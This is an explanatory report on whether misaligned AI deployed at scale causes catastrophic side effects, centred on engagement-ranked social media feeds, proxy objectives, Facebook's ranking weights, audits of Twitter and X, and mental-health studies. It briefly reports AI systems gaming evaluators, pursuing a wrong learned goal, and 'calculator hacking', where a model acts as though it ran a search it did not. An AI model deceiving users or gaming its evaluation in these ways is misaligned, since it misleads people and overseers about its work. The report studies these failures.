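# Whether misaligned AI deployed at scale could cause catastrophic side effects

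## What misalignment, side effects and scale mean

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. Most alignment research tries to prevent this in a single system, such as a chatbot, a robot or a program that ranks search results. But a misaligned system that billions of people use, or that runs as thousands of copies at once, can have consequences far larger than any one of its failures, and some researchers think those consequences could become catastrophic. The standard example is social media feeds that rank posts by clicks. Misalignment and scale can also occur separately, since a badly misaligned system may have only ten users, and a widely used one may harm millions while doing exactly what its makers wanted.

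### Proxies and side effects

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the system a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as clicks or approval. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. The evaluators' approval was a proxy for correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good objective. In another experiment in the same report, researchers trained an agent (an AI that takes actions over many steps) to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

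A side effect is a consequence that the system's objective leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave a reason to expect side effects to be worse than a random mix of good and bad. When the objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, a program that plans delivery routes only to minimise time will accept any amount of extra fuel use to save a second. Russell compares this to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for, since people may hate the solution if they care about one of the neglected variables.

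Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved the point formally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an included attribute, so the optimisation would not have converged.

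"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of their values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total value of 20. A machine told to maximise only the first two raises each to about 7.1 and, if values can't go below zero, leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14. If the feed starts out rich in diversity and well-being, total value rises before it falls, so the early results look like success.

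Russell's "often" is an important qualification. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, finds the claim likely where a system pushes its target to an unusually high value, and less obvious where the target only has to reach some plausible value, though not all modest-sounding goals are safe, as the title indicates. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the machine can make people better off if they can revise the proxy at intervals. Companies do retune their products, so a theorem about a fixed proxy doesn't apply to them directly.

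A small error in an agent's goal can have large effects. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a test that an agent passes if its values differ from human values in no more than a set share of the possible states of the world. When people regard no state as perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrongly valued state can let a catastrophic agent through. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two switches and therefore four settings. The agent agrees with the humans about three settings but gives the highest possible value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With enough optimising power, it brings about the collision. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different way. In its main example, a proxy that gives an intermediate step a twentieth of the final reward is enough to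 keep the agent at that step permanently, because reaching the real goal commits it to a long wait without reward.

These are existence results. Cross and colleagues prove that a disastrous goal can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one, and "catastrophic" in their theorem refers to the limit of unlimited optimising power. Thorstad (2026) makes the sceptical case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, yet nobody would need to worry about it, so someone who predicts disaster has to show that the error is of a dangerous kind. Thorstad adds that language models understand moral instructions too well to make the crude mistakes of the textbook examples. His support includes GPT-4o's refusal, in conversation, to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer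 research, which is weak evidence about how an agent would act under strong pressure to score well. The green tea argument does not depend on that evidence. A small error in a goal may produce enormous harm or none, and we cannot tell which just from knowing that a system is misaligned.

### Two senses of the word

People also use "misaligned" in two senses, which Großmann (2026) distinguishes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. In the first, a system is misaligned when it departs from a target that somebody specified, such as the intentions of its developer or user. An unauthorised or deceptive act is then misaligned even if it hurts no one. In the second, a system is misaligned when its results are bad for individuals or society, whatever anybody intended.

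Großmann's example is an AI that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The AI did well by the intentions and knowledge of that time. If Transformers later contribute to severe harm, we would have to call the AI misaligned in the outcome-based sense, although nothing about it has changed. It is also unclear when to stop counting outcomes, since the judgment could change again in 2050.

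If misalignment is defined by outcomes, the claim that misaligned systems cause great harm cannot be proved wrong, because any system that does no harm counts as aligned. The idea of intention makes this mistake easy, since after a disaster almost anyone can truthfully say they didn't intend it. Großmann points to negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time and not by how things turned out. From this point on, misalignment likewise means departure from a target fixed in advance, and harm alone does not prove it.

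The strict sense of misalignment can be hard to apply because it requires a record of what the designers or users wanted, and companies don't always publish one. Where the record is vague, it may be impossible to tell whether a system is misaligned. Targets can also change after release, since a widely used system may change the preferences of the people who judge it. Großmann calls this performative target shift.

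It also matters whose target we mean. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. A debt-collection program that hounds people exactly as the lender wished is aligned with the lender. The harm to debtors is what economists call an externality, a cost borne by people who are not party to a transaction, in this case the lender's deal with the software company. Better training would not help the debtors, because the program already does what the lender wants, but a rule about debt collection might.

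Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make a related distinction among misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm; misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what humans intend; and systemic risk, which arises from how AI fits into an economy or society, even if no single system behaves badly. They add that most real risks mix these causes.

### The arithmetic of scale

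If people use a system N times and each use fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np. With a billion uses and a failure rate of one in a million, that is 1,000 failures. A tester who tries 1,000 uses before release has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing any failures.

This gap is the starting point of Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Typical test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. For n queries with separate failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

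1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which climbs towards certainty as n grows, however small the individual terms, so long as they do not shrink too. For a harm so severe that one instance is a disaster, this is the number to watch.

OpenAI has published real rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026). The researchers replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to predict how often it would misbehave, then checked the predictions against actual traffic. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and found 35.2. Over a billion responses, that would be 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000. Most of their predictions were much closer, generally within a factor of two to five. Calculator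 hacking is also a minor deception, and Np measures how many failures occur, not how much damage they do. The researchers also warn about rare but severe failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but we should expect 100 such failures over a billion conversations.

Correlation between failures doesn't change their average number, Np, but it does change how widely the total varies around that average. In the earlier example of a billion uses and a one-in-a-million failure rate, the average is 1,000. If each failure is independent of the rest, like separate rolls of a die, the total will be close to 1,000, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 32. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that either every use fails or none does, there is a one-in-a-million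 chance of a billion failures and otherwise there are none. The standard deviation is then about 1 million.

Between these extremes, if ρ is the correlation between any two uses, the variance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

and the standard deviation is its square root. Very little correlation goes a long way here. Setting ρ to one in a million, far too small to detect by comparing pairs of cases, lifts the standard deviation from 32 to about 1,000.

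If damage simply adds up, the independent and the correlated deployments are equally bad on average, but often it doesn't. Hospitals that can treat a thousand people who took the wrong dose on different days in different cities could not treat a billion who took it on the same morning. Independent failures also start to appear early and keep appearing, so somebody has a chance to fix the cause before the thousandth. A perfectly correlated failure gives no warning, and a long clean record is little evidence against one. But failures with one cause may have one remedy, and a developer can sometimes repair every copy of a model with a single update.

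Real deployments lie somewhere in between, because copies of a model share their flaws but meet different users and inputs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that shared models can produce correlated errors, and says that how far these errors spread depends on how the deployments interact and which safeguards still work. It does not treat correlation as proof of an existential outcome. Proving that would require showing a credible path to a permanent end state despite the safeguards and society's chances to recover.

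### Five ways harm grows

Repetition is the simplest way for total harm to exceed the harm from a single incident. A chatbot that gives one dangerous medical answer in a million conversations will give about a thousand in a billion. But the harm per use stays the same, and the benefits grow with use too. If scale only added repetition, a widely used system would have no worse a ratio of harm to benefit than a rarely used one.

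That proportion no longer holds when failures are correlated, because many happen at once. If every bank in a country screens payments with the same model, one faulty update can block wages across the country on the same day.

Feedback occurs when a system's output affects its later input. In a study of predictive policing that Großmann cites, sending more police to a district produced more recorded crime there, and updates based on those records sent still more police. This loop could keep escalating even when the records were accurate wherever police went. Feedback depends more on time than on the number of users, so a small system left running for years may do more damage this way than a large one that somebody corrects every month.

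Interacting AI systems can cause harm that none of them would cause alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes cascading failures, conflict and collusion among these risks. For example, two trading programs that each sell when the price falls can drive it down together, although either one would be harmless in a market of human traders. Großmann concludes more generally that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned as a whole. He concedes that none of the experiments he cites on groups of AI agents established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

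Finally, a system can weaken the people or institutions that would have corrected its errors. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how routine success increases people's reliance on a system faster than the evidence warrants, while severe failures are too rare to reduce it again. If an insurer lets its experienced claims assessors go because its software is nearly always right, nobody is left to notice when the software is wrong. This may be the most worrying of the five side effects, since it makes the other four harder to stop. It is also the least measured of them in this report, because the paper presents a perspective and a framework but doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

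### What counts as far-reaching, and what to ask

Harm is far-reaching when it affects millions of people, or a whole market or public institution, even if each person loses only a little. Catastrophic harm is much worse. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, with eventual recovery still possible. They call a harm existential when humanity could never recover its potential. The number of people affected isn't enough to make a harm catastrophic, since an app that wasted ten minutes of everyone's day would only be a nuisance. Catastrophic harm therefore means death, ruin or the collapse of institutions people depend on, at a scale close to the 10% threshold. Legislators set their own thresholds for their own purposes.

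Three questions determine what a case is evidence for. The first is whether the system was misaligned, judged by what its designers or users intended beforehand. Anyone answering it has to specify whose intentions they are using. If a system did what was intended and still caused terrible harm, the case is evidence about business incentives or regulation, not misalignment.

The harm added by deploying an AI at scale depends on what would have happened without it. A thousand wrong diagnoses from a machine may replace two thousand from tired doctors, in which case repeating the error has not added harm. The assessment changes if the thousand errors all affect the same group of patients, or if doctors can no longer catch them.

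Harm is hard to notice when each person's share is small and other causes are at work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the societal effects of advanced AI diffuse and difficult to study, and reports that researchers struggle to measure or forecast its effects on education, work or political radicalisation. Even if a company can withdraw a faulty model in an afternoon, reversing the harm can take years if it requires training a new generation of claims assessors.

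## How social media feeds came to optimise engagement

Early social networks mostly listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. This became unworkable as posts multiplied. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking posts, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Most large platforms now start a feed with the posts that the user seems most likely to click, comment on, share or keep watching. The industry calls this activity engagement.

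At first, people wrote the ranking rules by hand. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes EdgeRank, the formula Facebook used in 2010. It combined a score for how close the user was to the poster with a weight for the type of post, and favoured newer posts. Engineers chose the weights, for example giving photos more weight than text. Machine learning later replaced most of the engineers' guesses with predictions based on what users did.

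Platforms could have trained their systems on what users said they wanted, but they had far less data on that. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on whether people finished a video, rather than on survey answers or thumbs-up clicks, because they had orders of magnitude more viewing records. Engagement also suited the business, because longer sessions and more frequent visits give a company more attention to sell. For this reason, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes feeds as good for "advertisers first and users second".

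### How a post gets its score

In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (2018), Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed, divided ranking into four elements: the available posts, signals about them, predictions of what the user will do, and a score for each post. Other platforms rank posts in much the same way.

When someone opens the app, a fast, rough filter first cuts billions of posts to a few hundred candidates, because scoring them all would take too long. On X, formerly Twitter, the candidates include posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the site, according to xAI's *x algorithm*, the description that accompanies X's ranking code. X released the code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X exposes algorithm secrets*.

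A model then estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or skip each candidate. In effect, it bases these estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists signals that include how many seconds the user has spent on status updates in the past 14 days and how many comments the post already has.

The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. If p₁ to pₙ are the predicted probabilities of n different actions, w₁ to wₙ are the weights that engineers have given those actions, and a is a multiplier for how close the user is to the poster, the score is

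a × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ).

The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first, with adjustments that stop a single poster from filling the screen. What the user does next becomes training data for later predictions. This creates a feedback loop, since people can react only to posts the feed has shown them.

Facebook did not publish its weights, but the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported them from internal documents. From 2018 a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives a range of 15 to 30 for comments, depending on their length. Accounts of the weight for reshares conflict, so the example below omits reshares.

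Suppose a neighbour posts a guide to claiming a heating grant, and somebody else posts that cyclists should be banned from the town centre. For every 10,000 people who might see each post, the model predicts these responses:

| Post | Likes (1 point) | Reactions (5 points) | Comments (30 points) | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating grant | 80 | 10 | 5 | 280 |
| Cyclists | 20 | 10 | 30 | 970 |

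The guide draws 95 responses and the cycling post only 60, but the cycling post scores about three and a half times as much, so it ranks higher in the feed. It ranks higher whenever a comment counts for more than 2.4 likes. The ranking would be the same even if 7,000 of the readers were glad to have seen the guide and only 2,000 the cycling post, because the formula doesn't measure whether readers are glad to have seen a post.

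The response rates in this example are realistic. Narayanan notes that people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and only a little over 5% even on TikTok. The algorithms are poor at predicting how a particular person will respond to a particular post, but they can predict accurately which posts will do well with large numbers of people.

### What happened at Facebook after 2018

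Facebook introduced these weights as part of a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Mosseri announced that the feed would favour posts that prompted conversation. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to internal documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

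The change mostly worked by the second standard. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. According to one memo, users considered posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

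Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were changing what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80% because of the new algorithm. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Both had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, and BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change. But Facebook's own data scientists also wrote that their approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report from outside the company that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

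Facebook was slow to correct the weight its feed gave to emoji reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, traced the changes through internal documents for the Washington Post. Facebook began counting every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017 and cut this to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, "toxicity" or low-quality news. Managers turned down proposals to lower the weight that year. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

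Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline made the weighting sound like a policy of rewarding anger, when the higher weight applied to all five new emojis. Anger's small share of the total points supports the objection. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, which at five points each comes to about 2 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes. Angry reactions could still matter a great deal for the posts that attracted most of them.

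Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts by halving their scores. This often failed because scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but some scored as much as a billion, and a post with half that score would still appear at the top of the feed.

Some of the fixes did not reduce engagement. After Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction when ranking posts, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Other fixes threatened engagement. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts that it expected to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff wanted to extend this to other subjects, but according to an internal memo Zuckerberg said the company would not do so if there was "a material tradeoff" with its interaction measure. In 2021 Facebook trained a model on user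 surveys to demote posts that people considered "bad for the world". The first version worked but made people open the app less often, so the company used a weaker one.

Facebook also cut the weight of reshares to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that this fix also backfired by favouring posts that start arguments, though he had no later documents to check this against. The example above shows why he may be right. If the guide's ten reactions are all "love" and the cycling post's are all "angry", the later emoji weights still put the cycling post far ahead, with 920 points to the guide's 250.

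### When a proxy can do unlimited damage

Facebook's problem resembles the one described in a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a machine maximises some of the things people value and reduces the rest. In their example of a content recommender, the loss stops at about 30% of the total value, because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would not increase what the machine maximises. Their main result concerns cases where the loss has no such limit.

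The result assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute and that the machine raises its proxy as high as possible. The outcome becomes arbitrarily bad under two further conditions. Pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Well-being then ends up below whatever minimum people say they would accept.

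A two-attribute case shows how this happens. Let r be revenue and w well-being, let people value their sum, and let the limit on resources be

eʳ + eʷ ≤ 2.

The sum of revenue (r) and well-being (w) is highest at r = 0 and w = 0, where it is 0. A machine that optimises only revenue lowers w to free resources for r. At w = −5, revenue is about 0.690 and the total is about −4.3. At w = −10, revenue is about 0.693 and the total is about −9.3. The machine gives up those last five units of well-being for roughly 0.003 units of revenue, and it would make the same trade again because its objective includes revenue but not well-being.

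Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the machine leave every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult when the designers don't know everything they have omitted. The second is to revise the proxy at intervals, which does not always help. In the worst case, a machine could do great damage for a tiny gain before the first revision, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the machine never wastes resources, people can guarantee steady improvement by always choosing as the proxy the attributes they currently care about most, and revising it before the machine has moved too far. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome, at least in the model.

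Real feeds depart from these assumptions in several ways. Companies can revise their proxies, and they can stop optimising long before engagement reaches its maximum. In the model, once the proxy is at its maximum, any improvement to a neglected attribute lowers the proxy. Facebook's feed had not reached that point, because removing the angry reaction did not reduce activity. Platforms also use more than one signal. According to 2021 testimony published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, established platforms typically don't aim simply to maximise short-run engagement. However, the theorem still applies to a proxy that combines several signals if the proxy is fixed and omits something people value.

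Real feeds also look worse than the model because the people who can correct a proxy may not want to, and the chance to correct it then does little good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person who revises the proxy also suffers from its faults. At Facebook, users and the public suffered from them, while executives decided on revisions partly by their effect on engagement.

### What audits of Twitter and X found

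Facebook's internal findings can't show how much of the anger came from the ranking, because people also choose whom to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separated these two causes on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

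The engagement feed contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the other political side than the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. If ratings followed a bell curve, its average tweet would be more hostile than about 59% of those in the chronological feed. Its tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the algorithm chose, by 0.17 standard deviations.

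Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Across all topics, they preferred the engagement feed to the chronological one by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on people's stated preferences by picking, from each person's roughly twenty tweets, the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the one ranked by engagement. But almost all the improvement came from dropping tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this bias. The pool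 of tweets was small, and engagement ranking had selected half of it, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better.

The audit covers two weeks, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. It may also understate the effect of ranking. People follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, and writers learn what kinds of posts it promotes, so the chronological feed used as the baseline already reflected some of the algorithm's influence.

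Later research has compared feeds with users' values. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used a language model to score posts on X for 19 basic values taken from psychology, such as caring, tradition and pleasure, and gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed. In the feeds of 47 users, values focused on the self scored 4.14 on average and values focused on society 1.55, with pleasure and novelty scoring highest. The study does not show that the algorithm caused this difference, since people may post more about pleasure than about caring.

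The same users could re-rank their feeds with a slider for each value. The resulting order had almost no correlation with X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues go too far in taking this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see, because the sliders ignored everything else that makes a post worth reading, such as whether it concerns a friend or a subject the user follows. In the larger experiment these users came from, people shown their own re-ranked feed beside X's version could tell which was which only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

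In a newer study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users in autumn 2024 and compared the "For You" feed that X's algorithm selected with a baseline, the feed of accounts the users followed. Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect the users' stated values, while the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers trace this mainly to replies. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to things that annoy them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from other interactions. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, for reasons the researchers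 could not establish.

The study was observational, so its claim about replies is inferred from patterns in the data. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed much of it. He wrote in August 2026 that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that X had since multiplied the model's weight by 15 for posts from friends. He said this reduced ragebait roughly tenfold, but gave no data for that figure.

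### Misaligned with whose intentions?

Facebook had two aims for its 2018 ranking change, and the documents show that both were real. Zuckerberg said beforehand that he wanted closer bonds and greater well-being, while internally the company wanted to keep people active. Whether the ranking counts as misaligned depends on which aim it is judged by. It was misaligned with the public aim in the strict sense, because its designers wanted meaningful contact and the system optimised for comments, including those from strangers quarrelling about race. But it served the internal aim, so someone who regards the public statement as mere publicity will conclude that the feed was aligned with the company all along.

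Whether the harm counts as misalignment also depends on the date. In 2018 the rise in angry posts was an unwanted result of a poorly chosen proxy. By 2020 staff had told executives about it, and the executives kept some of the weights responsible because changing them might reduce engagement. From then on, misalignment with the company's intentions explains less of the harm, much of which is better described as an externality that the company knew about.

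*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses a broader definition, under which an AI is misaligned whenever its reward differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans". Engagement is not the same as welfare, so feeds are misaligned on this definition, but so is almost any system that a company runs for profit. The definition identifies a real gap between reward and welfare, but it does not distinguish an engineering mistake from a deliberate choice by the company.

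Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* that misalignment always depends on who is involved and what is at issue. They find Russell's claim that social media AI is already misaligned with humanity "compelling", but prefer to measure misalignment as the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group, human or AI, have incompatible goals. If half of 100 users want a calm feed and half want a lively one, the score is just over 0.5. This reflects a real difficulty, since no single feed can satisfy both halves. But disagreement among users can produce a high score by itself, so the score alone doesn't show whether the feed is at fault.

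The evidence of misalignment is clearest for users. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm chose political tweets that users said they wanted less than the alternatives, and in 2024, X's algorithm favoured posts at odds with users' stated values. These feeds were therefore misaligned with many of their users on politics, whether or not they benefited the company. But what people say they want isn't always a better guide to their preferences than what they do, since someone who asks for serious news but watches cooking videos every evening may simply like cooking videos.

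### Do feeds make people more predictable?

A more troubling hypothesis is that a feed changes users' tastes rather than just misjudging them, because people who always respond to the same kind of post are easier to keep engaged. Nobody would have to intend this. If the software learns from engagement over weeks or months, and showing someone more extreme posts makes their later clicks easier to predict, training would favour showing those posts.

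This would require the system to optimise for the long run. The formula described earlier scores each post by the user's likely response to that post, so it doesn't reward making next month's responses more predictable. Long-run effects can still influence the feed, because companies compare versions of it by how many people return, and a version that happened to change people's tastes might be chosen. But according to Narayanan, companies can't usually run these tests for six months, and reserve long ones for a few important decisions.

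The best evidence that a feed can change people comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their opinions became more conservative on some subjects, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, so the earlier exposure seems to have had a lasting effect, possibly because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm and still see their posts in a chronological feed.

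The experiment shows only the first part of the hypothesis, that a feed can shift opinions. It does not show that people became more predictable, or that the algorithm shifted their opinions because predictable people engage more. A feed that happened to favour conservative posts would have the same effect. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking on political polarisation, so feeds may not shift opinions on every platform.

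Similar claims have needed correcting before. Milli and colleagues point to studies which found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube videos through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there step by step. And if feeds had been making people highly predictable for a decade, it is a little surprising that people on most platforms still respond to only 1 post in 100. This is weak evidence against the claim, since people might respond even less often without the algorithm.

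To test directly whether algorithmic feeds make people more predictable, researchers could randomly assign people to algorithmic or chronological feeds, then later show both groups the same posts and measure how well a single model predicts each group's choices. The model would need the same amount of data on everyone. Otherwise, it might predict the algorithmic group's choices better only because it had more data on them. For now, there is more direct evidence that feeds have changed the behaviour of people who write posts than of people who read them. The Polish party's staff could say what they had changed, by how much and why.

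## What engagement-ranked feeds did to users and societies

Critics blame social media for a rise in teenage depression, for political hatred and for helping to cause mass killing in Myanmar. Most of the research on these claims compares people who use a platform with people who don't, or who stopped. These comparisons measure the combined effect of everything on the platform, including private messages and photos of other people's parties, so they can show that it harmed its users but not that ranking by engagement was the cause. Far fewer studies have tested the ranking itself.

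### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges gradually until September 2006, when it let in the general public. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered rollout as a natural experiment in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national student health survey. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it.

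This method rules out lasting differences between colleges, and national events that affect all students alike, as explanations. It assumes that mental health at the two groups of colleges would have changed in parallel without Facebook, which may not hold because the more selective colleges got Facebook earlier. The result also held in a comparison of students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time.

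Facebook's arrival at colleges raised an index of students' poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, had less money or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their classmates drank. Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook made students compare their own social lives unfavourably with others'.

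Engagement ranking can't explain this result, because Facebook had no feed at the time. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, makes this point about the study, which the US Surgeon General had cited in a warning about young people and social media. Some of the harm that people attribute to algorithms may therefore come from seeing so much of each other's lives. Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. The estimate requires strong assumptions, as they acknowledge, and extrapolates from the first few semesters of a very different website.

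### Paying people to log off

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on quitting social media, which took place before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid a random 27% to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest to do so for only the first week. Because everyone quit for at least a week, both groups knew the study was about quitting, which made the six-week group less likely to report feeling better just because they expected to.

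People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was not significant by the researchers' own standard after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. By comparison, the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Young people's emotional state, measured on a different index, fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.

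Leaving Facebook brought a little over a fifth of the benefit of a typical psychological intervention. Participants mostly replaced Facebook with other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore shows how Instagram compares with other apps, but provides little evidence about how using a phone compares with spending time away from it. In an exploratory analysis, leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 more than other users.

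In the only one of these well-being experiments that varied just the ranking, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on or off did not significantly affect well-being. This is evidence against the idea that ranking makes people unhappy, although the participants were adults on a single platform, and people who dislike a feed can use it less.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews that pool experiments on cutting down or quitting social media have reached opposite conclusions. They usually report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants and found that using social media less reduced depressive symptoms by a g of 0.25. A larger review, *Effect of Social Media Constraints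 on Mental Health* (June 2026), covered 35 studies and 7,160 people and found a reduction of 0.22.

Other researchers have found no benefit from restricting social media use. Christopher Ferguson concluded in 2024 that the average effect across 27 experiments was not statistically different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed his data in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and disagreed, objecting that he had ignored how long each restriction lasted. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues also found no benefit, according to PsyPost, but they included only studies in which adults gave up social media completely. The two reviews with positive results also included people who only cut down.

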